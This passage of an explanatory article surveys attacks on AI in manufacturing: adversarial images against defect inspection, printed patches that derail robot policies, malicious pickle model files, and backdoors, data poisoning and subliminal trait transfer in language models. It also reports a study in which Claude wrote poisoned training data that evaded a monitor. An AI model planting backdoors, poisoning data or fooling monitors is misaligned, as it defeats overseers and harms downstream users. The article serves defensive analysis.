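It is less clear that a cracked casting would pass inspection. The attack's stated aim is to raise the scores of good parts and lower those of faulty ones. But the printed loss function, applied to a faulty part, lowers the scores of the defective patches and raises those of the sound patches around them. Since about ten patches decide the result, such a part could still set off the alarm, with the system pointing to the wrong place. The AUROC can't show whether faulty parts would pass, because hugely inflated scores for good parts would also reverse the ranking.

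The scoring rule makes false alarms easier to cause than missed defects. To get a good part rejected, an attacker only has to raise the scores of about ten patches out of 1,024. To hide a crack that covers 30 patches, the attacker has to lower the scores of nearly all 30 without raising those of ten others.

### What the defence restores

Khan and Krawczyk's defence has two stages and leaves the encoder unchanged. In the first stage, the software scores eight versions of the photograph, most of them shifted by a few pixels, and takes the median score for each patch. The shifts weaken the attack because the attacker tunes the altered pixels to the exact grid of 14-pixel patches. In the second stage, a small network adjusts each embedding before the software compares it with M. The network was trained on altered and noisy versions of the reference photographs to recover the original embeddings.

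The table shows results with four reference photographs per product. VisA and MPDD are two further collections, and MPDD consists of metal parts. Each cell gives the AUROC for detecting faulty parts, followed by a localisation score (PRO), which measures how well the highlighted areas cover the defects. All figures are percentages.

| | Unaltered images, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | Unaltered images, with defence |
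|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5 / 92.4 | 25.8 / 11.3 | 76.2 / 64.4 | 97.7 / 91.9 |
| VisA | 91.2 / 92.5 | 24.9 / 20.7 | 61.8 / 72.1 | 89.5 / 91.3 |
| MPDD | 78.7 / 90.5 | 32.1 / 5.9 | 59.4 / 59.2 | 76.3 / 84.4 |

The paper reports main gains of about 27% in detection and 51% in localisation. These are percentage points and match the smallest gains in the table. On MVTec-AD, detection improved by 50 points. The paper also reports that performance on unaltered images drops by no more than 3%. The table supports this for detection, but localisation on MPDD dropped by about six points.

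After a gain of 50 points from a very low start, the inspection system is still poor. An average AUROC of 76.2% means that when a good part is compared with a faulty one, the system rates the good part as more likely to be faulty nearly a quarter of the time. Results also differed widely between products. Under attack with the defence on, the AUROC was still 99.9% for leather but only 24.1% for screws, so the system still usually rated good screws as more likely to be faulty than defective ones. Doubling the number of reference photographs to eight raised the figure for screws only to 44.5%.

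These results also come from an attacker who ignores the defence. When Khan and Krawczyk let the attacker calculate gradients through both stages, detection fell to 67.1% on MVTec-AD and to 55.4% on MPDD, which is close to guessing. On VisA, this attack did slightly worse than the simple one, which suggests that a stronger attack is possible.

A larger encoder didn't help. With the same defence, two bigger versions of DINOv2 scored 68.0% and 69.8% under attack on MVTec-AD. PatchGuard is an inspection model trained from scratch to resist attacks, using each collection's full set of photographs of defect-free products. Under the simple attack, its detection scores were 68.3% on MVTec-AD, 75.8% on VisA and 70.6% on MPDD, so it beat the defended DINOv2 system on two of the three. A factory with thousands of such photographs may therefore get more robustness by training its own model than by using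 a shared encoder, but four photographs are too few to train one.

### Who could alter an inspection image

This attack changes the digital image after the camera has taken it. The attacker would have to control the camera, the connection or the inspection computer, and would need a copy of the stored embeddings. Someone with that much access could also replay an old picture of a good part or change "reject" to "pass". A subtle alteration has an advantage over these methods only in narrower cases, such as when someone later checks the stored images against serial numbers or watches the images on a screen.

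An attacker without access to the computer would have to change the part itself. Such attacks use stickers, printed patterns or projected images and don't require access to the digital picture, according to *SpaNN* (2025), a study of how to detect them. A supplier that wants bad castings accepted could easily mark them. But AnomalyDINO looks for any difference from the good samples, so a sticker would probably raise the score and get the casting rejected, unless the sticker's image patches resembled clean metal to the encoder. Khan and Krawczyk leave physical changes to future work.

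Slight changes spread over the whole surface would be harder to see but also harder to deliver, because the attacker calculates each pixel change for one photograph and the next will differ in position and light. The first stage of the defence, used alone with shifts of no more than seven pixels, raised detection under attack on MVTec-AD from 25.8% to 53.7%, which suggests how much such differences matter. Factories try to keep conditions constant, but *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* lists lighting, fixtures, material batches, wear and calibration among the things that still change. These changes make a physical attack less reliable, but they are also a more common threat to the inspection system than attackers are.

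### How a robot policy turns pictures into movements

Robots are easier to attack physically, because an attacker can put something in front of the camera without touching the software. In robotics, a policy is the program that chooses the next movement, and the vision-language-action models described earlier are policies.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenVLA turns a camera image and an instruction into arm movements. Two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, each produce a set of embeddings from the image, and the policy joins the two sets. A small network called a projector converts the result into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes the image and the instruction as one sequence, and a final component turns its output into numbers that control the arm, typically three for position, three for rotation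 and one for the gripper. After the arm moves, the camera takes another picture and the process repeats.

Other policies differ mainly in the last stage, which produces the robot's movements. Pi-0, for example, starts from a random sequence of movements and refines it over several steps until it fits the picture and the instruction.

A robot chooses each movement from a new camera image, so an object that stays in view affects every decision. One wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, which may lead to another wrong movement, although a good policy sometimes corrects itself. Researchers therefore count completed tasks instead of single errors. Their usual attack is a patch (here a printed square, not one of the encoder's small patches) of limited size, in any colours.

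### One patch on five robot policies

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. The researchers designed a patch using only one policy, FastWAM, and then tried it on FastWAM and four others. Three of the five, FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, are "world action models", which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The patch is 25 cm square and consists of a 50 by 50 grid of coloured squares. In 8,000 rounds of adjustment, the researchers chose the colours that most changed FastWAM's internal values just before it produces movements. They did not aim for any particular wrong movement, so one patch could be used for many tasks.

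The tests took place in LIBERO, a simulator with four families of tasks. Each policy attempted 40 tasks from ten starting positions each, for 400 trials per condition. The patch lay flat beneath the first object the robot had to move. It had no physical effect in the simulator, so it could not snag the gripper. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
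|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to design the patch) | 95.5 | 62.25 | 35.25 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.25 | 41.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 41.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.5 | 49.25 |
| pi-0 | 93.0 | 76.25 | 24.25 |

A second patch, optimised separately with a different measure of change, gave similar results. Each figure comes from 400 trials, so drops this large can't be due to chance.

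The random patch is a control with the same size and position as the designed patch. It still lowered pi-0's score by about 17 points and FastWAM's by 33, so part of the damage comes from having any strange pattern under the object. For pi-0, the patch's design accounts for the remaining 52 points. A plant could see the random patch's effect without an attacker if someone leaves a patterned sheet of packaging on the bench.

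The averages also combine very different results across families of tasks. In one family, which tests whether the robot handles the right object, Cosmos Policy's success rate fell from 100% to 8%, while the random patch had no effect. In another, which depends on where objects are, the same policy still completed 82% of tasks.

The patch's position mattered almost as much as its design. When Liu and colleagues moved the patch to a fixed spot on the table, away from the target, pi-0 completed 50% to 77% of tasks and OpenVLA-OFT completed 75% to 86%. An attacker therefore has to know which object the robot will handle and put the patch under it. The attacker can also choose which part of a task fails. When the researchers put the patch under the second object in six tasks that involved moving two objects, the five policies completed 10 of 300 attempts, and in 87% of the failures the robot had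 already handled the first object correctly.

The patch may transfer for reasons other than a shared foundation model. Pi-0 and OpenVLA-OFT are built on different language models, though both contain a SigLIP encoder. All five policies also perform LIBERO's tasks almost perfectly, so each was presumably trained on that benchmark's demonstrations. If so, the patch may partly exploit what they learned there, and it could work less well on robots that different factories had trained on their own tasks.

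The earlier study by Lu and colleagues found a much larger gap between related and unrelated policies. They designed their patch on OpenVLA. A version of OpenVLA-OFT, a direct descendant, fell from 98% to 6%, while the unrelated Pi-0 fell only from 92% to 86%. In November 2025 it would have been reasonable to conclude that a different design gave a robot considerable protection.

Liu and colleagues' results make that conclusion look premature. They also tested Lu and colleagues' method, but used FastWAM as the source policy to redesign the patch and placed it beneath the target object. With this patch, Pi-0 completed 49% of tasks. The method was essentially the same, so much of the difference must come from the source policy, the patch's placement and its apparent size in the camera images. No one has separated the effects of these three factors.

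### Attacking a robot through its ancestor

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, asked whether an attacker without access to any robot policy could attack one using only the public model it was built from. OpenVLA was built from Prismatic-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures and has never controlled a robot.

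They designed their patch to shift the picture's embeddings, as output by the projector, away from their original values, and to remove traces of the instruction's words from the language model's middle layers. If the instruction mentions a bowl, those layers normally represent part of the picture in a way that resembles the word "bowl", and the patch suppresses that resemblance. Most of the patch's effect came from shifting the embeddings.

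The patch covered 5% of the camera image and reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 69% to 33%. It reduced the success rate of UniVLA, another descendant of Prismatic-7B, from 93% to 46%. A random patch, used as a control, lowered the rates to 49% and 68% respectively, so the control effect again accounts for a good part of the drop. The tasks used to design the patch made little difference. OpenVLA's success rate also fell to 33% when Pang and colleagues designed the patch using footage of real robots doing other tasks instead of the LIBERO pictures.

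Patches were much less effective when they were designed on models that OpenVLA doesn't descend from. A patch designed on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's Llama 2 language model but has a CLIP encoder, left OpenVLA at 44%. One designed on PaliGemma, which has a different language model and only a SigLIP encoder, left it at 49%, no better than a random patch. This difference is the clearest evidence that a robot can inherit a weakness from the public model it descends from. It also suggests that the encoder matters more than the language model, although the researchers didn't vary either one on its own.

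The attack failed on pi-0.5, the successor to pi-0. With patches designed on PaliGemma, the model it was built on, pi-0.5 still completed 92% to 94% of tasks, compared with 95% with a random patch and 97% with no patch. Pang and colleagues suggest that training for robot control changed much of PaliGemma, so the original model no longer closely resembles the policy. They also suggest that pi-0.5 may smooth out the disturbance because it refines its movements over many steps.

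The second reason fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' results, because pi-0 also refines its movements step by step and did worst of all five policies. Pi-0.5 may cope better with odd things in view. A random patch lowered its performance by two points in one study, whereas a differently placed random patch lowered pi-0's by about 17 in the other. The two studies used different policies, source models and placements, so neither shows whether pi-0.5 would withstand a patch designed on another robot policy and placed under the right object.

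### From the simulator to the factory floor

Nearly all these figures come from simulation. Lu and colleagues use the column heading "physical" for patches that they designed on footage of real robots but scored in the simulator. Those patches were weaker. The OpenVLA-OFT version that completed 6% of its tasks with the simulator-designed patch completed 40% with the "physical" one. They also tested the attack on an actual robot, which failed all three attempts at each of three tasks. Nine failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%, and the researchers report no random-patch control for this test.

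Liu and colleagues also printed their patches and report that both disrupted a real robot, but they describe the set-up and results only in a supplement. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports large drops in success both in simulation and on real robots. Its attacker sees only the beginning of a robot's run and must use one fixed patch for the rest, whereas earlier work unrealistically assumed that the attacker could watch the entire run before designing the patch.

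Printed patches can disturb real robots, but the large trials don't show how often. There are reasons to expect weaker effects than in simulation. Lu and colleagues point to clutter, motion blur and distorted perspective in real footage, and note that a real arm's smoothed movements can reduce the effect of some bad decisions.

Tests of these patches have treated viewpoint more realistically than lighting. Liu and colleagues fixed the patch in place in the simulated scene, so its shape in the image changed as the wrist camera moved, and it disappeared when something covered it. Pang and colleagues pasted theirs into the camera image at a random position, where it could hide the object the robot needed. Both teams varied brightness and contrast while designing their patches, but Liu and colleagues turned this variation off for the tests. Shadows, glossy prints or automatic camera exposure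 could reduce a patch's effect by an unknown amount.

The most likely attacker is someone who can enter the work area or who supplies things that end up in it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) assumes an attacker who can place one patch in view but can't touch the model, the instruction or the robot's settings. A cleaner, a visitor or a delivery driver could do this. The study also makes its patches look natural, which would make them harder for an operator to notice, and tries to steer the robot towards a chosen movement rather than just make the task fail. But to design the patch, the attacker needs either the policy's gradients or a way to submit pictures and read the robot's planned movements, and a visitor would have neither. Printed packaging or labels might be a simpler route, since they routinely enter the robot's view, but none of these studies reports a test on a production line.

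In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) at Siemens describe fine-tuning pi-0.5 to pack accessory bags at a plant in Erlangen, Germany. They controlled the lighting with light panels and used fixtures to hold the box and the bin in place. This fixed setup could help an attacker, who would know exactly what the camera sees, but it would also make a stray A4-sized pattern conspicuous. The pile of bags would cover a patch at the bottom of the bin for most of a run.

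Even without an attack, the robot's success rate didn't meet Siemens's expectations after 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours of data. In 65% of the failures, the bag's contents ended up on top of the product, where they would stop the box from closing flat. Sometimes the robot picked up two transparent bags at once because it couldn't detect the boundary between them. Many failures began with a poor camera view. A 93% success rate in a simulator is therefore a misleading starting point for estimating how much a patch would harm a robot's performance in a factory. A policy that handles transparent plastic poorly may be easier to disrupt, or its success rate may have less room to fall.

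*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports similarly ordinary problems. During a long run on an electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea, the system stopped three times, once because solder jammed in the feeder and twice because the operator forgot to load cables. It also ended two cable insertions too early. Neither factory study attributes any failure to an attacker. Two sites are too few to show how common such attacks are elsewhere, and a plant might not recognise one, since a part dropped because of a printed pattern looks much like a part dropped for any other reason.

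## Defects that travel inside the model

A defect can also reach a product inside the model that its maker downloads. The model file may contain a program that runs as soon as someone loads the file. The model may have a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark on a casting. Or it may have learned unwanted behaviour from training data written by an attacker, who did not need access to the model. Poisoned training data is also a common way to plant a backdoor, so these defects overlap, but they enter at different points and different people can find them.

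### Programs hidden in model files

A model file is mostly a long list of numbers, but loading some model files can also run a program. PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries, has traditionally saved models with pickle, a format from the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can include an instruction to run any program. On an inspection computer, such a program could copy photographs or change "reject" to "pass" while the model itself still gave correct answers in every test.

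Anyone who uploads or repackages a model can add a program like this. Fine-tuning comes too late to help, because a developer has to load the file before training. This defect is easier to detect than the others, since anyone with the file can scan it for suspicious instructions without loading it. Hugging Face does this with scanners from outside security firms.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security firm Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The flags cover files that can run code when loaded, operations that can do harm while the model runs, and suspected backdoors. The researchers searched for the models' names in public code and software packages, and looked up which other models and applications used them.

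| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models found there | What uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuning by others | 136 | 419 descendants |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Of the flagged models, 22% appear in public code, in a total of 21,313 places. Most of the packages are container images, which are ready-to-run bundles that firms install on their servers.

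A flag means only that a scanner found something in the file that could be dangerous. The flagged model with the most references is one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone loaded the model, let alone that an attacker exploited it. The count also misses references in private code and names that a program assembles as it runs. The researchers cite work in which current scanners failed to find programs hidden in pickle files.

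They also examined how programs load 289 of these models. They found 554 places where the flagged problem could matter, and 553 of them lacked protection. In 272, the developer had used a function with no safeguard against unsafe pickle files. In 261, a safeguard existed but the developer had left it out or switched it off. The other 20 involved the Keras and TensorFlow libraries. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict loading by default, so some programs that left the safeguard out, rather than switching it off, may be safer than these counts imply. Still, none of the recurring code patterns included a check that the file was the one its publisher had released.

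### One classifier and its 24 descendants

Apart from test models, the flagged model with the most references is a multilingual sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. A customer-service product might use it to pick out angry messages. The model has more than 655,000 downloads and was flagged for pickle code that runs when the model is loaded. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications. Five of the repositories, including Activepieces, a tool for automating office work, ship it in container images.

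Other developers have fine-tuned the classifier into 24 models, which have been downloaded 11,925 times in total. Only four have moved to SafeTensors, a format that stores a model's weights without executable code, and the rest kept the older file type. Scanners had not checked most of the 24 models, but several triggered warnings about the code their files call.

The 20 descendant models inherited a file format in which someone could hide a program, but this doesn't show that a hostile program spread to them. Fine-tuning normally writes a new file from the weights in the computer's memory, and that file would not include a program hidden in the old one. The people most exposed to the original file are the developers who loaded it to fine-tune it and the users of products that still load it directly.

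Attackers can also tamper with the software that loads the model. Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack on YOLO, a family of object-detection models from the firm Ultralytics. The attackers altered the code that downloads and opens the models so that it first ran cryptocurrency-mining malware, which a scan of the model files would not have detected.

### Backdoors and what fine-tuning does to them

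A model's architecture is the sequence of calculations it performs with its weights. Someone who can edit the architecture can add a branch that checks the input for a trigger and overrides the answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights and would normally leave such a branch in place. Product makers with the model's files could find the branch by comparing the architecture with the published one, if they know what to look for. Researchers have built such attacks from ordinary TensorFlow operations. None of the 289 models that Nguyen and colleagues examined closely was flagged for a backdoor, so for now the threat is better documented in experiments than in use.

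A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because it is not a separate component. The same weights used to recognise a crack also produce the wrong answer when the trigger appears. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor unless a test picture happens to contain the trigger. A product maker with the weights can search for unusual behaviour, but has to guess the trigger mark's appearance, size and position. A customer who reaches the model over a network can only send inputs and observe the outputs.

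Fine-tuning corrects errors that show up in the training data. If none of the product maker's photographs contain the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors there, so fine-tuning does not directly correct it. Other changes to the weights may weaken the backdoor as a side effect, but not if the encoder is frozen.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured this side effect in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they tested only three mixtures, which was too few to show why.

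Earlier findings on large language models, which Souly and colleagues summarise, are also inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to survive later training in larger models, but they had not planted the backdoors during the original training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors during the original training that same year, and these survived the usual training that turns a model into an assistant, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters.

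Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviour that a product maker wants to keep. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) ran safety tests on seven public models fine-tuned from Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. The seven scored about three points lower on average than Meta's own assistant version. Most of the drop came from one model that lost 14 points, while another gained six. A firm can't assume that fine-tuning has removed a hidden defect or kept the provider's safeguards.

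### How few poisoned documents are enough

Providers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, but they needed only 250.

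Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write normally but produce gibberish after the trigger.

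With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the text, and a larger training set gave no protection by itself.

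Gibberish is simple to teach and easy to notice. An attacker could still use it to disable a maintenance assistant on command, but getting a model to misread one type of engineering drawing might take many more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. They also did not study image encoders or test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a raw language model into a commercial assistant. The attacker would also need the provider to collect the documents and keep them after filtering.

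The same pattern held when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. Tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. This matters to product makers who buy labelled examples from contractors, though Souly and colleagues note that there has been little research on how easily an attacker could poison data that way.

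The provider can best detect poisoned pre-training data because it holds the data, which product makers usually can't see. Product makers can inspect their fine-tuning data, but checking each batch separately may miss poisoning.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can make a poisoned batch more effective. They fine-tuned a small network that recognised handwritten digits on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7s.

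Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised that figure to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network almost never made this mistake. Adding the same number of clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had no such effect, so the increase didn't come simply from more data. The clean pictures of 0 to 4 made the patch work on digits that the attacker had never touched. The patch already worked without them on the digits 0 to 4, which the poison had included.

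In the poisoned pictures, the digits 0 to 4 and the patch always appeared together, so the network could link the label 7 to either. Clean pictures of the same digits had no patch and were not labeled 7, which ruled out the digits and left the patch.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a language model, Qwen3-8B. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second copy, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael and never if it mentioned another name.

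They propose a simple formula for how much of the hidden trait the trained model shows when the trigger appears:

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

L is the share of the trait, n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The similarity q is 1 if the clean examples involve exactly the same task without the trigger, and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. Adding 100,000 unrelated clean examples instead leaves it at about 3%.

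Once there is plenty of similar clean data, the last term almost disappears and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This resembles what Souly and colleagues found with poisoned documents that were always surrounded by ordinary text. The two results may be connected, but Clarke and colleagues did not test pre-training. The formula also does not explain why 50,000 poisoned examples were enough to teach another model, Gemma, without any clean data. Apart from the digit network, the experiments used two small language models and poison that the researchers made themselves.

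A camera maker that buys labelled photographs might reasonably train a trial model on them alone, find nothing wrong and add them to its own photographs. If the purchased set contained this kind of poison, the maker's own similar photographs could make the backdoor work. The maker therefore has to train the trial model on both sets together, and even then someone has to test it with the trigger.

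Screening individual examples has limits too. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic asked a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model behave badly but would pass a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test favoured the attacker, because Claude could practise against the monitor. The monitor is also only one of Anthropic's defences, so product makers who rely on screening alone have less protection than Anthropic does.

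### Traits that pass through distillation

Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers contained no German words, so no reader could have seen what a model would learn from them. The method comes from experiments on "subliminal learning" that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. In one example, they told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. Some students then began to favour cats, but not when teacher and student had started from different weights.

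A model with two weights, u and v, shows why the starting weights could matter. Both weights start at 0. The model's answers about numbers depend on u + v, and its preference for cats depends on u alone. Giving the teacher a preference for cats raises its u to 1, which also changes its number answers from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to copy those number answers. This training raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the student ends up with half the teacher's preference for cats.

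Suppose a student has a different internal arrangement, in which the number answers depend on v − u. Training it to copy the same answers raises v to 0.5 and lowers u to −0.5, which reduces its preference for cats.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for one small training step. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the outputs on the training data respond to each weight. The student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of JᵀJΔ and Δ, which measures how far the two changes point the same way, is |JΔ|², which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the data is about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

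Real training takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof guarantees nothing about the later ones. Kitkana and Arora (2026) examined those later steps in a small digit classifier in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They found that the student's steps tended weakly toward the teacher throughout training, which helped transfer the trait.

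More recent results differ on how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set. It also depended on the instructions that accompany each request. In one test, a student trained and tested with the same standard instructions mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers. Without the instructions, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the original model's 9%. Clarke and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all of Gemma's weights, although in most runs it faded later in training.

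*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer even between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Its experiments used models without assistant training, which may partly explain why the findings differ from earlier results. Transfer is easier to explain and produce when models share a starting point, but using models with different starting points no longer looks like reliable protection.

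Product makers face the clearest risk when they use a fine-tuned version of a public model to train another copy of the same model. The 2025 evidence suggests that a compact camera model with a different design would be harder to affect this way, though nobody has tested this on industrial images. Filtering the training data by content can't catch a trait that isn't in the content. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments, but a product maker can't shuffle inspection labels without ruining them. Testing the finished student model is more practical, and Nief and colleagues' results suggest using the same instructions in the test as in the product.

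### What signatures, file formats and inventories establish

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists signed files, isolated loading and component inventories among the defences against supply-chain tampering. Each can address a narrow part of the problem.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this file. If a repackager adds a program or changes one weight, the check fails. The check would also reveal tampering by someone who broke into the hosting site, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, as long as the signing key was kept elsewhere. But if a provider unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents, its signature on the resulting model would still be valid. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the provider's signature does not cover the new file. Whoever did the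 fine-tuning would have to sign the result and record which signed model it came from.

A product maker can get part of the benefit of signatures without using them by storing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and comparing it with the hash of each new download. A match shows that the file is the one the firm tested, but not who made it or whether it was sound to begin with. Nguyen and colleagues note that Hugging Face advises developers to fix their downloads to a particular version, but nothing forces them to.

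SafeTensors removes the danger of a program hidden among the weights. It keeps the weights themselves unchanged, so converting a file doesn't remove a backdoor or behaviour learned from poisoned data. It also doesn't cover code that comes with the model in separate files. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where developers explicitly allowed such code to run. Converting an old pickle file is itself risky, because the usual method loads the file first, which can run any program hidden in it. Doing the conversion on an isolated computer with no access to the plant's network would limit the damage.

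A component inventory, sometimes called an AI bill of materials, lists the models, data and software in a product. When somebody finds a defect in an encoder, a firm with an accurate inventory can look up which of its cameras contain that encoder. The inventory can't show that any component is free of defects. Developers of ordinary software already have tools that warn them when they use a package with a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models, and recommend machine-readable vulnerability records that would carry warnings along fine-tuning chains.

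Such warnings only work where someone has recorded the links between models. Of the 16,977 flagged models, 3,765 name a parent model on Hugging Face, and the others either have none or don't declare it. Distillation is even harder to trace, because a camera maker could correctly list every file in its product without naming the model that labelled its training images.

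## Why separate products fail on the same cases

In a monoculture, many separate decisions depend on the same model or on closely related ones. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. An altered image that causes errors in many products is like that disease. But products in a monoculture can also fail together without an attacker, because they get the same ordinary cases wrong.

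### When a better model leaves everyone worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared model can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their setup, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order and taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use a ranking from a vendor that serves both. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they share its mistakes.

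Suppose there are three candidates, two good and one unsuitable. A firm's own ranking puts the unsuitable candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The vendor's ranking puts that candidate first 5% of the time, second 45% and last 50%.

If both firms do their own ranking, the firm that chooses first makes a bad hire 20% of the time. If it hires a good candidate instead, the second firm makes a bad hire when its own list ranks the unsuitable candidate first (20%), or second behind the candidate already hired (half of 30%), a total of 35%. The two firms therefore make 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.48 bad hires on average. If both use the vendor's ranking, they take the first and second names on the same list, and the average is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50.

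A firm that went back to its own ranking while the other kept using the vendor's would raise its chance of a bad hire from 25% to about 27%. So both firms use the vendor's more accurate ranking, and both end up slightly worse off than if the vendor had never offered it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a case exists however accurate the firms' own rankings are, if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate.

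The loss in the example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there.

The paradox also depends on competition. Two factories that inspect their own castings don't compete for them, so the theorem barely applies to their cameras. It would apply more directly to two manufacturers that use the same model to choose among a few suppliers. For inspection, it matters more how often models with a common origin make the same mistake.

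### How often models err together

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures shared failure by dividing the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the models' errors were independent. For example, if three models each fail 10% of people and their errors are independent, all three will fail the same 0.1%. If all three actually fail 0.5%, the ratio is 5.

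They expected models with shared components to have higher ratios. Sharing training data reliably raised the ratios on three datasets about people, but sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. They tested CLIP for images and RoBERTa for text, and the results depended heavily on how they adapted the model. Training only a simple classifier on top of the frozen model consistently led to more shared failures than fine-tuning did. A foundry with few labelled photographs would sensibly leave its encoder frozen, which makes it more exposed to shared errors as well as to attacks.

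Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many more models. They examined how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, focusing on cases where two models were both wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. On average, the models picked the same one 60% of the time. In another collection, with 349 models and usually ten answers per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

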